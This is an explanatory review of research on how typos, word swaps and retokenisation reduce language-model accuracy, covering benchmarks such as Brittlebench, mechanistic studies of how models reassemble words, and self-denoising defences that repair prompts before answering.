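|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
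| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The 6.49-point figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is an average of the largest drop on each benchmark, so it doesn't measure the effect of a typical typo. If typos lower a model's score on some benchmark by two points and split words lower it by seven, only the seven enters the average. Picking the worst of several noisy scores also exaggerates the harm, because one of them will usually be low by chance. Typos alone lowered Claude's MMLU score by roughly 2%.

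Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. This may be because models cope well with ordinary rewording, but the study also raises the possibility that GPT-4o's paraphrases made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. The experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that human paraphrases might do more harm.

Padding, which adds stray quotation marks and newlines that carry no information about the question, had the most uneven effect across models. The largest drop in accuracy was under one point for GPT-5 and more than 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

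Perturbations affect models unequally, so they can change which model looks best. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts a swap between neighbours the same as a complete reshuffle, so the rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, is more informative. When prompts had no worked examples, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or newlines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or spaces around punctuation.

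As the researchers added more typos to each prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B declined fairly steadily. They also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with pairs of different perturbations. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single perturbation did, and the order of the two edits could change the effect. This test covered one model on one benchmark, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

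### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of how someone typed it. *Brittlebench* separates these cases by asking each question in several versions. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, let D stand for the question and P for the version of the prompt. The total variance of Y then splits into two parts:

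Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The term before the plus sign is the variation due to difficulty, which is how much the model's average score across all versions of a question differs between questions. The term after it is the variation due to the prompt, which is how much the score varies between versions of the same question, averaged over questions. The brittleness score is the prompt's share of the total. For a model tested on several benchmarks, the researchers divide the sum of the prompt variances by the sum of the total variances.

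Here is an invented example with four questions in four versions each.

| Question | Correct answers | Average score | Variance between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The averages in the third column have a variance of 0.172, and the variances in the last column have a mean of 0.0625. These add up to 0.234, so the brittleness score is 0.0625 ÷ 0.234, or about 27%. Only question D contributes to the prompt's share, because it is the only one the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others.

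The prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares don't translate directly into lost accuracy, because an accurate model has little variance overall and a few unstable answers can make up a large share of it. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly in every version and the other five correctly in half of the versions. Its brittleness score is 51%, even though 95% of its results never change.

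The score also includes randomness in the model's answers. The researchers ran each version only once, so they can't tell whether an answer changed because of the edit or would have changed anyway on a second run. When a model's output is partly random, they therefore treat the share they attribute to the prompt as an upper bound.

Guessing creates a similar problem. A model that picks at random among four options answers about a quarter of the versions of each question correctly, so nearly all of its variance counts as sensitivity to the prompt. The prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The researchers suggest that many models have reached a similar level of competence on these benchmarks, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. This is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA weaker models that often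 guess could produce the same pattern.

### Typing errors in questions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, deliberately left the instruction clean and put typos only in the samples. They tested 18 open models on language inference, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and translation, in up to 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It replaces letters with neighbouring keys, swaps letters typed by different hands, and alters long words more often than short ones. It leaves numbers unchanged because altering them would change the answer. A typo rate of 10% means about one typo for every ten words.

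Realistic typos did less harm than arbitrary ones. At an error rate of 40%, one small Gemma model's accuracy on mathematics problems was 42.7% with MulTypo's errors, but 26.0% with errors from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models' training data may have contained similar human typos. Studies that insert random letters may therefore overstate the harm done by ordinary typing mistakes.

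Losses also depended on the language. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their average English score but 17.5% of their Bengali score. The Gemma models scored slightly higher in English with typos than without, but lost 11.9% of their Russian score. English and other languages in the Latin script were generally more robust, with some exceptions. These losses are relative, as in PDR.

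Worked examples raised scores but barely changed how much typos lowered them. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found that two examples removed most of the drop caused by a damaged instruction. The likely reason is that a model can infer the task from examples when the instruction is unclear, but examples don't help it work out the meaning of a misspelt question.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested four models on errors from the same typing program and combined those errors with second-language English. A separate program rewrote each prompt in beginner-level English with features typical of speakers of one of eight languages, such as Arabic or French.

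Their experiments include IFEval, a benchmark of requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. In IFEval the typos are in the instruction itself, although each instruction applies to a single sample rather than a whole batch. The table compares IFEval with MMLU, where the typos are in the questions.

| Model | MMLU, clean | MMLU, 70% typos | IFEval, clean | IFEval, 70% typos |
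|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 80.8% | 78.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 50.1% | 56.0% | 37.7% |

At this typo rate, GPT-5.2 lost 4.9 points on MMLU and 25.5 on IFEval. DeepSeek and Qwen also lost at least twice as much on IFEval as on MMLU. This is the best evidence here that damaged instructions can still seriously impair a strong commercial model. However, the typo rate is extreme, at about 14 errors per 20 words. IFEval's checks are also strict, so a typo in a word that the answer must contain could change the requirement itself. On AlpacaFarm, where another model judged answer quality, GPT-5.2 lost less than one point at the same typo rate.

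Second-language English lowered MMLU scores more than typos did. With no typos in the text, GPT-5.2's score still fell by between 12.0 points (French) and 16.9 points (Arabic). Some of this loss may come from the rewriting, since an advanced exam question is difficult to put into beginner's English without losing detail.

Liu and colleagues test whether second-language English and typos make each other worse by adding their separate accuracy losses and subtracting the loss when both are present. A result of zero means the losses add up, and a positive result means they overlap. They report strong overlap on MMLU for GPT-5.2, averaging about 11 points, but their accuracy figures don't support this. For Arabic at the highest typo rate, the separate losses of 16.9 and 4.9 points add up to 21.8, and the loss with both present is 21.6. The differences for the other languages are similarly small.

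The accuracy figures show strong overlap for Llama 3, but this result depends on a doubtful clean MMLU score. That score, 69.2%, is identical to Qwen's, and Llama's accuracy falls by 10.5 points at the lowest typo rate, where no other model loses more than two. If the clean score is wrong, both the sudden fall and most of the overlap could disappear. For the other three models, the losses on MMLU are roughly additive.

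In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a milder and perhaps more typical case, errors in written French. They made two altered versions of each of 4,200 questions from seven kinds of task. Depending on the question, they omitted apostrophes, removed accents or replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys. The heavier version kept the lighter one's errors and added more, until about 5% of words were missing an apostrophe or about 10% had one of the other changes. The task instruction stayed the same.

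The heavier errors lowered the overall accuracy of the six models by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Keyboard typos did the most harm, with losses of 0.89 to 4.02 points. The scoring method may have helped keep these losses small. Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers, so a model could not lose marks by replying in the wrong format.

Most of the answers that changed from right to wrong had been only slightly more probable than the model's next most probable answer. Yu and colleagues took the questions each model had answered correctly and sorted them by this gap in probability. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest rate of new errors.

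### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models usually lose less accuracy when the errors are in the questions. In the French experiment, Qwen3-8B lost 1.8 points with the heavier errors, the 14B model lost 1.3 and the 32B model lost 0.7. The Gemma models followed the same pattern. In the multilingual experiment, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score at a typo rate of 10%, while the largest lost 3.7%. The OLMo models, trained mainly on English, also became more robust with size, but the middle size did worst among the Qwen models.

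The advantage is smaller in *Brittlebench*. The largest accuracy drops from word-level changes range from 9.27 points for Qwen3-4B to 7.54 for Qwen3-32B, and Claude Opus 4.5 loses only about a point less than Qwen3-32B. Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee more reliable probabilities. In the French experiment, Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy than the 14B model, but the error in its predicted probabilities rose more on a standard measure.

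There is little evidence on how model size affects robustness to errors in the instruction itself, and it is inconsistent. It comes mainly from the Qwen2.5 models in NoisyPromptBench, where the largest model was the most robust to replaced words but the least robust to misspellings. The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.2, so the figures don't cover any model released after the middle of 2026.

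Step-by-step reasoning might be expected to help, since it gives a model the chance to work out what a garbled question means before answering. The *Brittlebench* researchers tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, using typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Writing out its reasoning made Claude more accurate overall but barely more robust. The drop from perturbation went from 2.79 points to 2.38, a reduction of about 15%. (The study gives 17%, which seems to come from dividing by the smaller number.)

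Errors in the question also made Claude's written reasoning worse, as judged by GPT-5, and better reasoning was associated with higher accuracy. The multilingual results are consistent with this. On mathematics problems, which require several steps, the Qwen models' accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest typo rate, whereas their scores on language inference hardly changed at a rate of 10%. The comparison is rough because the typo rates differ, but Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast between the two tasks more generally.

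## Why a small edit can change the model's answer

Misspellings mostly cause a language model to misread the instruction, because they can break a familiar word into pieces that the model has trouble recognising. Replacing or deleting a word mostly removes information, which can leave text that is easy to read but no longer describes the task.

### How one letter breaks up a word

Language models receive text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser divides the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed list, and converts each one to a number. Most current tokenisers keep frequent words whole and split rare ones, so "unhappiness" can become "un", "h" and "appiness".

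*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a typo changes tokenisation. "Young" is a single token, but adding one letter makes it "youneg", which the tokeniser splits into "you" and "neg". Both pieces appear often in the model's training data, but neither has anything to do with age.

An extra letter changes both the spelling and where the tokeniser splits the text. Researchers can study the splits separately through retokenisation, which leaves the text unchanged but splits it in unusual places, for example dividing "young" into "y" and "oung".

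Splitting text into unusual tokens can by itself lower a model's accuracy a lot. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, reported in *Broken Tokens?* (2025).

| Model | Usual tokens | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% |

When the question was split into single characters, OLMo did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, even though every word was spelt correctly. Qwen's accuracy fell much less. These conditions are extreme because the cuts run through the whole question, while a typo breaks up only one word.

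### Unusual cuts compared with visible typos

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared retokenisation with typos. One test used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems described in English. They made many altered versions of each problem, either by splitting some of its tokens into smaller ones or by adding typos to the description. Each typo either doubled a letter or replaced it with one from a neighbouring key. OLMo 2 7B then wrote one program for each version.

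The researchers measured how often at least one of k attempts passed the problem's tests. This rate rises with k even if most attempts fail, so it doesn't directly measure the accuracy lost to one bad instruction. At k = 1, it is the average success rate. For every k, the model did better with typos than with retokenised text, and it did best with clean text and some randomness in its output.

Correctly spelt text split into unusual tokens was therefore harder for the model than visibly misspelt text. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos lead to more varied attempts because they change the wording as well as the token boundaries. A simpler possibility is that the typos did less damage. The retokenised prompts contained more tokens than the misspelt ones, which suggests that retokenisation broke up more of the text. The experiment doesn't control for this difference, so it can't show how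 much of a typo's harm comes from the changed token boundaries and how much from the wrong letter.

They also looked inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers representing that token in its context. For the last token of each prompt, they calculated

displacement = hidden state with the altered prompt − hidden state with the clean prompt

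During OLMo's training, the average displacement from both typos and retokenisation shrank in every plotted layer except the last, where it grew. The model was learning to treat altered prompts more like clean ones, although the difference never disappeared. Only a rescaling step separates the last layer from the one before it, so the growth there may partly reflect a change of scale.

Another of their tests shows that the model can recover almost all of the content of retokenised text. The model received a passage in unusual tokens and then had to predict the same passage in its usual tokens. Its average surprisal per token fell from about 2.5 to 0.06, where zero means perfect prediction.

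### How models put words back together

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied where this reassembly happens in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They split words that are normally a single token into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they checked which token in the model's vocabulary was closest to the hidden state of the last piece. If the closest token was "cats", they counted the word as recovered.

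At layer 15, the model had recovered more than 80% of the correctly spelt words that were split in unusual places, but only about 40% of the words split by typos. If a word counts as recovered when it appears in any layer, these figures rise to 93% and 66%, so about a third of the misspelt words never appeared. The test is strict, because a hidden state can carry much of a word's meaning without being closest to that exact token. Still, the gap suggests that a wrong letter makes recovery harder than unusual splits alone.

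The model seems to recover a whole word from its pieces in two stages. In the first two or three layers, the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, gathers information from the earlier pieces into the last one. The feedforward parts of the following layers, which process each token separately, then supply the whole word from a store that Kaplan and colleagues call an "inner lexicon".

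To test the role of the feedforward parts, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word. These outputs came from only about 5% of layers, but deleting them reduced recovery from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little or no effect. The deletions also made the model worse at naming the capital of a country whose name had been split. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 41%, compared with 74% after random deletions.

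In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind NoisyPromptBench, tested whether models need the recovered words to answer questions. They gave three models text divided into single characters. If h is the hidden state of a character and w is the direction that represents the word it belongs to, they replaced h with

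h − ⟨h, w⟩w

where ⟨h, w⟩ measures how strongly h points in the direction of w. This removes the recovered word and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. Accuracy dropped substantially when they began doing this in the early layers, but hardly changed when they began in the late ones. An early start also meant altering more layers, because each intervention continued to the end of the model. The results for late starts are therefore easier to interpret: by then, the model had already used the recovered words.

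When the same researchers stopped the characters of a word from exchanging information through attention, even in only the first five layers, the models recovered fewer words. Models with stronger recovery in the early layers generally lost less accuracy, and larger models in the same family did better. On a set of school science questions, splitting the text into single characters lowered the accuracy of the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model by 24.5 points, but that of the 7B model by only 2.3. If this trend continues in larger models, broken tokens probably don't explain the 72B model's large loss on misspelt instructions in NoisyPromptBench.

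### Neurons that respond to typos

These deletion and attention experiments used correctly spelt words, but Tsuji and colleagues studied typos. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they chose definitions it had answered correctly without typos, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word.

They looked for neurons, the individual units in the feedforward parts, that were unusually active when the definition contained a typo. To avoid picking neurons that merely respond to extra tokens, they also tested correctly spelt definitions cut into the same number of tokens as the misspelt ones. Each neuron's score was

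score = activity with typo − the larger of (activity with clean text, activity with extra cuts)

They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons" and switched them off. The table gives the resulting accuracy for three sizes of Gemma 2.

| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean definition | Definition with one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 100% | 86% |
| 2B | Random | 98% | 87% |
| 2B | Typo neurons | 84% | 73% |
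| 9B | None | 100% | 93% |
| 9B | Random | 99% | 96% |
| 9B | Typo neurons | 93% | 90% |
| 27B | None | 100% | 95% |
| 27B | Random | 98% | 94% |
| 27B | Typo neurons | 96% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons hurt performance more than switching off random ones, but the drop was at least as large on clean definitions as on misspelt ones. The 2B model lost 16 points on clean text and 13 on text with a typo. These neurons probably help the model process words in general and become more active when a word is misspelt. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

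The evidence for specialised attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention mechanism, is weaker. The heads that responded most to typos spread their attention widely over the text instead of concentrating on a few tokens. But in the two larger models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off these. The 27B model's accuracy on clean text fell to 35% with the random heads switched off and to 69% with the typo heads switched off.

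Gemma 2 had many typo neurons in the first fifth of its layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in the last fifth. All three also had many in the middle layers, where Tsuji and colleagues think the model uses the wider context to work out the intended word, based on earlier research into what different layers do rather than a direct test. In Gemma 2, more typo neurons were active between 20% and 40% of the way through the model when it answered correctly despite the typo. Given this and the results from Llama 2, successful repair most likely happens in the early and early-middle layers, though some models may rely on later layers too.

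### When the instruction loses its meaning

Reassembling words doesn't help when the word is wrong. If an edit changes "sentences" to "penalty", the model can recognise "penalty" correctly and still fail to identify the task.

Agrawal and colleagues examined whether perturbed instructions caused larger performance losses when their meaning was further from the original. They used the model E5 Mistral to convert each clean instruction, and each perturbed version, into a list of 4,096 numbers. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is higher when the model represents the texts as more alike, and compared it with the performance drop rate (PDR).

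The correlation between similarity and PDR was −0.695 for DeepWordBug's misspellings and −0.547 for TextFooler's word replacements. A correlation of −1 would mean that PDR fell in a straight line as similarity rose, and zero would mean no linear relationship. Based on the squared correlations, differences in similarity account for about 48% of the variation in PDR for misspellings and 30% for replacements. Rank correlations were slightly stronger, at −0.733 and −0.593.

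These results fit the idea that loss of meaning causes loss of accuracy, but they don't establish it. More edits usually make an instruction both less similar to the original and harder to follow, whatever the reason for the difficulty. The tasks and models also differ in how much accuracy they lose, which could strengthen or weaken the correlation.

E5 Mistral, which measures the similarity, also processes text through a tokeniser, so a misspelling can change its output even when a person would see no change in meaning. Low similarity may therefore mean that the misspelling disrupted E5 Mistral, just as it disrupted the tested model. This could explain why the correlation is stronger for misspellings, which usually preserve meaning, than for replacements, which often don't. The difference could also be due to chance, since the correlations come from only eighteen clean instructions and two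 models.

A better test would vary meaning and readability separately. Researchers could change the same number of words in each instruction, using misspellings that people can easily correct in some and correctly spelt words that change the task in others.

### What can still be recovered

Alajrami and colleagues illustrate the difference with four examples from an adjective-order task. The model chooses between two phrases, such as "old fiberglass surfboard" and "fiberglass old surfboard". The clean instruction is "Which sentence has the correct adjective order".

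| Edit | Instruction the model received | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words deleted | "sentence correct adjective order" | Right |
| Misspellings added | "Which sntnc has the correct adjectivee order" | Right |
| "Correct" replaced | "Which sentence has the following adjective order" | Wrong |
| "Sentence" and "order" deleted | "Which has the correct adjective" | Wrong |

The model answered correctly when the instruction contained "sntnc" but not when it contained "following", although only "following" is a real word. The examples are not a controlled test, because each row uses a different pair of phrases, a guess would be right half the time, and there are no answers to the same questions with clean instructions. One failure involved choosing "blue driving car" over "driving blue car", which might be difficult under any instruction. The model was a version of Llama 70B already trained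 on perturbed instructions, so an ordinary model might have done worse with the misspellings.

These examples still contain clues that a defence can use to recover the original wording. "Sntnc" keeps most of the letters of "sentence", and the words around it make other readings unlikely. Restoring the usual spelling also restores the usual token, so the model no longer has to reassemble the word internally. Missing stop words are similarly easy to fill in from grammar.

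"Following" gives no such help, because it fits the grammar of the sentence and a spelling checker would accept it. Even if a defence identified it as the wrong word, the instruction alone wouldn't be enough to determine whether the right one was "correct", "incorrect", "usual" or another word that fits equally well but requires a different answer.

Other parts of the input can sometimes help identify the intended task. A sample with two phrases that differ only in the order of their adjectives suggests what the question is about, and the labels "positive" and "negative" suggest a sentiment task even after "sentiment" has become "emotion". A defence that sees only the instruction can use the labels if they appear there, but it can't use the samples. It can then only guess the most likely task, and a wrong guess would affect every sample that uses the repaired instruction.

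## Self-denoising: the model repairs its instruction first

Agrawal and colleagues used the same model, either Llama 3 or Flan-T5, to repair the instruction and then do the task, so basic self-denoising needs no second model or training. A related method, self-denoised smoothing, repairs many masked copies of an input in a similar way.

### The repair prompt

The repair starts with a meta-prompt, in which the model is told that an adversarial attack may have altered the sentence that follows. The model must recover the original without changing any word on a given list, and reply with only the corrected sentence. Three examples follow, each pairing a damaged instruction with its clean version, and then the instruction that needs repair.

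The worked pairs come from MNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They begin as follows:

| Damaged | Clean |
|---|---|
| "Uncovering whether the made coupling of condemns revealed" | "Identify whether the given pair of sentences demonstrates" |
| "Specifies if the made coupling of condemns exposure" | "Determine if the given pair of sentences displays" |
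| "Can the ratio between the offered penalty be" | "Does the relationship between the given sentences represent" |

Agrawal and colleagues also tried pairs from a mixture of tasks, but the MNLI pairs gave better results in validation. All three MNLI pairs illustrate replaced words rather than misspellings. Even so, plain self-denoising removed most of the loss from misspellings, lowering the average PDR from 0.077 to 0.016, so the models apparently needed no spelling examples to correct spelling. It removed only about a quarter of the loss from word replacements, lowering the PDR from 0.174 to 0.130.

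The pairs may also help more in this experiment than they would elsewhere. TextFooler draws its replacements from a fixed embedding, so the same odd substitutes tend to recur. Most of the CoLA instructions contain the word "sentence", so a pair that corrects "condemns" to "sentences" is a useful hint for repairing them.

The list of protected words presumably contains the class labels. This matters for QNLI, whose negative label is "not_entailment". Without this protection, a model might remove the underscore when repairing the instruction, and the task model might then give an answer that a strict scoring program rejects. The attack never altered a label, so the labels in the instruction were always correct. Outside the experiment, a label could contain a typo, and a list copied from the damaged instruction would then protect the typo.

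The model writes the repair with greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the same damaged instruction always produces the same repair. Software then runs the task as usual, combining each sample with the repaired instruction instead of the damaged one.

### Two instructions and repeated repair

In the iterative version, the model keeps correcting its own output, using the same meta-prompt and worked pairs each time, until a round leaves the text unchanged or it has done five rounds. The next table shows repairs of the two damaged sentiment instructions introduced earlier. The inputs are real, but all the repairs are invented.

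| Stage | Misspelt instruction | Word-swapped instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it" | "Estimating the emotion of the given text and classify it" |
| Round 1 | "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it" | "Estimate the emotion of the given text and classify it" |
| Round 2 | No change, so the process stops | "Identify the emotion of the given text and classify it" |
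| Round 3 | | No change, so the process stops |

The misspelt instruction returns to its original wording in one round, and a second round changes nothing. The word-swapped instruction becomes grammatical, but "emotion" remains because "identify the emotion" is correct English. This may not matter much, because the labels still make it clear that the task is about sentiment. A repair can therefore recover most of the accuracy, which is all that PDR measures, without restoring the original wording.

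With greedy decoding, once a round leaves the text unchanged, every later round will too, so the process can stop there. But the unchanged text can still be wrong, as the "emotion" example shows. Each round starts from only the latest version, so a detail lost in round 1 is unlikely to return. Agrawal and colleagues found that repetition improved the average result slightly, although the PDR on QNLI rose from 0.085 to 0.091.

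### Training the model to repair instructions

Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to make better repairs, using LoRA. This method keeps the original weights frozen and trains small additions to some of them. They applied it to two matrices in each attention layer. The query matrix helps determine which other tokens a token draws information from, and the value matrix determines what information it passes on. If W is one of these matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

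W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

where B and A are the trained additions, r is the dimension they share, and α controls how strongly they affect the result. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 64, as in this experiment, B and A together contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. With α = 16, the model adds a quarter of their product to W.

The training data, which Agrawal and colleagues named AdvMix, consists of 2,882 pairs of perturbed and clean texts. AdvGLUE, the benchmark of altered samples, supplies 2,530 pairs from the tasks QQP, MNLI and RTE. RTE, like MNLI, tests whether one text follows from another. The other 352 pairs come from PromptBench, a library of clean and perturbed prompts, and are instructions for MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases. The model went through the data ten times, with the same meta-prompt and worked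 pairs as in ordinary self-denoising.

About 88% of AdvMix therefore consists of samples, although the purpose is to repair instructions. None of the pairs comes from the three test tasks, but AdvMix includes texts altered by TextFooler and DeepWordBug, the two programs used in the test, along with nine other kinds of attack. The fine-tuned model was trained on the same kinds of error it later had to repair, so its results are weaker evidence of how well it would repair unfamiliar ones.

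The fine-tuned model, applied iteratively, was better than the untrained version at repairing replaced words, with a PDR of 0.072 compared with 0.125, but worse with misspellings, at 0.030 compared with 0.015. It also lowered accuracy on clean instructions by a point, possibly because the training encouraged it to change something every time. The description of AdvMix mentions no training pairs in which both texts are clean.

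### Correcting whole questions

A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had tested a similar method on questions from MMLU. In their "re-pass" strategy, one model corrects the question and another answers it. The correcting model received a short request to fix any errors and output nothing else, with no worked examples. Mistral 7B answered the questions, and the corrector was ChatGPT-3.5, Mistral itself or Llama 2 7B.

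The experiment used 1,000 questions, with each kind of error at four levels, from about 5% to about 35% of words. The table gives Mistral's accuracy before correction and the change in percentage points after it. The figures for damaged questions are averages over the four levels.

| Questions | Before correction | ChatGPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.4% | +0.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 |
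| Speech-recognition errors | 46.1% | +2.9 | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| Scanning errors | 45.8% | +2.6 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| Grammatical errors | 48.0% | +1.9 | +0.3 | −3.7 |
| Typing errors | 45.6% | +3.9 | +1.6 | −1.4 |

ChatGPT-3.5's corrections raised accuracy for every kind of error at every level. On questions with typos in a quarter of their words, they raised it to 51.0%, compared with 50.4% for questions that never had errors. A difference that small is probably chance, and so are some of the smaller gains in the table. Llama 2's corrections lowered accuracy in all but one of the sixteen noisy conditions. All three correctors are now old, so these results mainly show how much harm a weak corrector can do.

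Mistral's self-correction is the closest equivalent to self-denoising, and its main weakness is the accuracy it loses on clean questions. The messages with errors usually aren't identified in advance, so a system has to correct all of them. If correction lowers accuracy by 3.8 points on clean questions and raises it by 1.6 on questions with typos, it improves overall accuracy only when more than about 70% of questions contain typos. Wang and colleagues found noise of some kind in a little over 40% of the chat messages they examined.

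In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, plain self-denoising lowered accuracy on clean instructions by only 0.1 points. Their models had the worked pairs and protected words to guide them, but the texts were also easier to correct safely. An instruction to classify a sentence contains mostly predictable words, whereas an exam question contains names, quantities and technical terms, and changing any of these can change the answer.

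### Robustness of Prompting

*Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate way to correct questions, called RoP. In RoP, a model writes the correction prompt instead of a person.

In the error-correction stage, GPT-4o first introduces errors into clean questions. A model is then given several pairs of damaged and clean questions and writes a prompt for turning the damaged version into the clean one. For misspelt questions on one dataset, the resulting prompt was a request to correct the spelling and improve readability while preserving the meaning, formatting and answer choices. In the guidance stage, a model uses corrected questions and their answers to write a second prompt, with instructions for the answering model on how to solve the problems.

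In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 answered questions from six sets of mathematical problems. Its average accuracy was 84.3% on clean questions with no defence. The next table gives its accuracy on damaged questions. The column for reasoning examples shows results for chain-of-thought prompting, which adds problems solved step by step to the prompt but does not correct the question.

| Error | Example | No defence | Reasoning examples | RoP |
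|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or shuffled letters | "times" to "tmies" | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Lookalike characters | "times" to "tîmês" | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Words out of order | "3 times" to "times 3" | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Words that sound alike | "be" to "bee" | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant details | an extra sentence about buying a clock | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

RoP had the highest average for every kind of error, but for the first four its lead over reasoning examples was less than three points. Its lead was large for irrelevant details, where the correction prompt included an instruction to remove anything that didn't affect the calculation.

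Mu and colleagues generated a separate correction prompt for each kind of error, so RoP always had a prompt suited to the damage. In practice, users' messages don't come labelled as needing spelling corrected or irrelevant sentences deleted, and many would need neither. The paper's accuracy tables also report results on clean questions without RoP but not with it, so they don't show whether RoP harms questions that need no correction.

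Much of the benefit comes from correction alone. Mu and colleagues tested the two stages separately on three of the datasets. With misspelt questions, correction alone raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 5.3 for the full method. With words that sound alike, the gains were 4.3 and 7.6 points.

They also told GPT-3.5 to correct the question and answer it in the same response. This did worse than no defence in four of six tests and better in only one. Separate calls may help because the model can do one job at a time, but the result may not hold for newer models. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports more success with Qwen3-30B, which can reason at length before answering. On school mathematics problems containing noise characters, the researchers either told the model to remove the noise or gave it an example. Accuracy improved,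 in one case from 57.5% to 72.8%. Rewriting misspelt or shuffled problems during the reasoning also helped, except when the damage was too severe for the model to work out the meaning.

RoP is not always strictly self-denoising. GPT-4o wrote the prompts in the main experiment and, according to the method description, could also make the corrections. If it did, some of the improvement came from using a stronger model. A further test on three datasets used GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4o.

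| Error | Gain with GPT-4o | Gain with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or shuffled letters | 7.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lookalike characters | 9.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Words out of order | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Words that sound alike | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Irrelevant details | 3.7 points | 0.7 points |

Mu and colleagues call the improvements with GPT-3.5 significant and stable. This is fair for spelling, but the gains for word order and irrelevant details are too small to support the claim.

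Stronger answering models had less to gain from RoP. On a set of 254 difficult multiple-choice problems, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini lost an average of only 1.3 points when the questions contained misspellings, and RoP recovered all of that loss. When the words were out of order, the models scored 84.4% with RoP, above the 82.8% they scored on clean questions without a defence. Correcting the questions can't by itself raise the score above the clean one, so the guidance prompt or chance must account for some of the gain.

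### Would a spell-checker do?

An ordinary spell-checker takes less compute than a language model and can't invent a new sentence. Mu and colleagues compared RoP with pyspellchecker, which looks up each word in a dictionary. If a word is missing, the program chooses the most common dictionary word within two single-letter edits, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

| Questions and error | No defence | Spell-checker | RoP |
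|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq, changed letters | 89.2% | 86.4% | 95.3% |
| MultiArith, changed letters | 87.0% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
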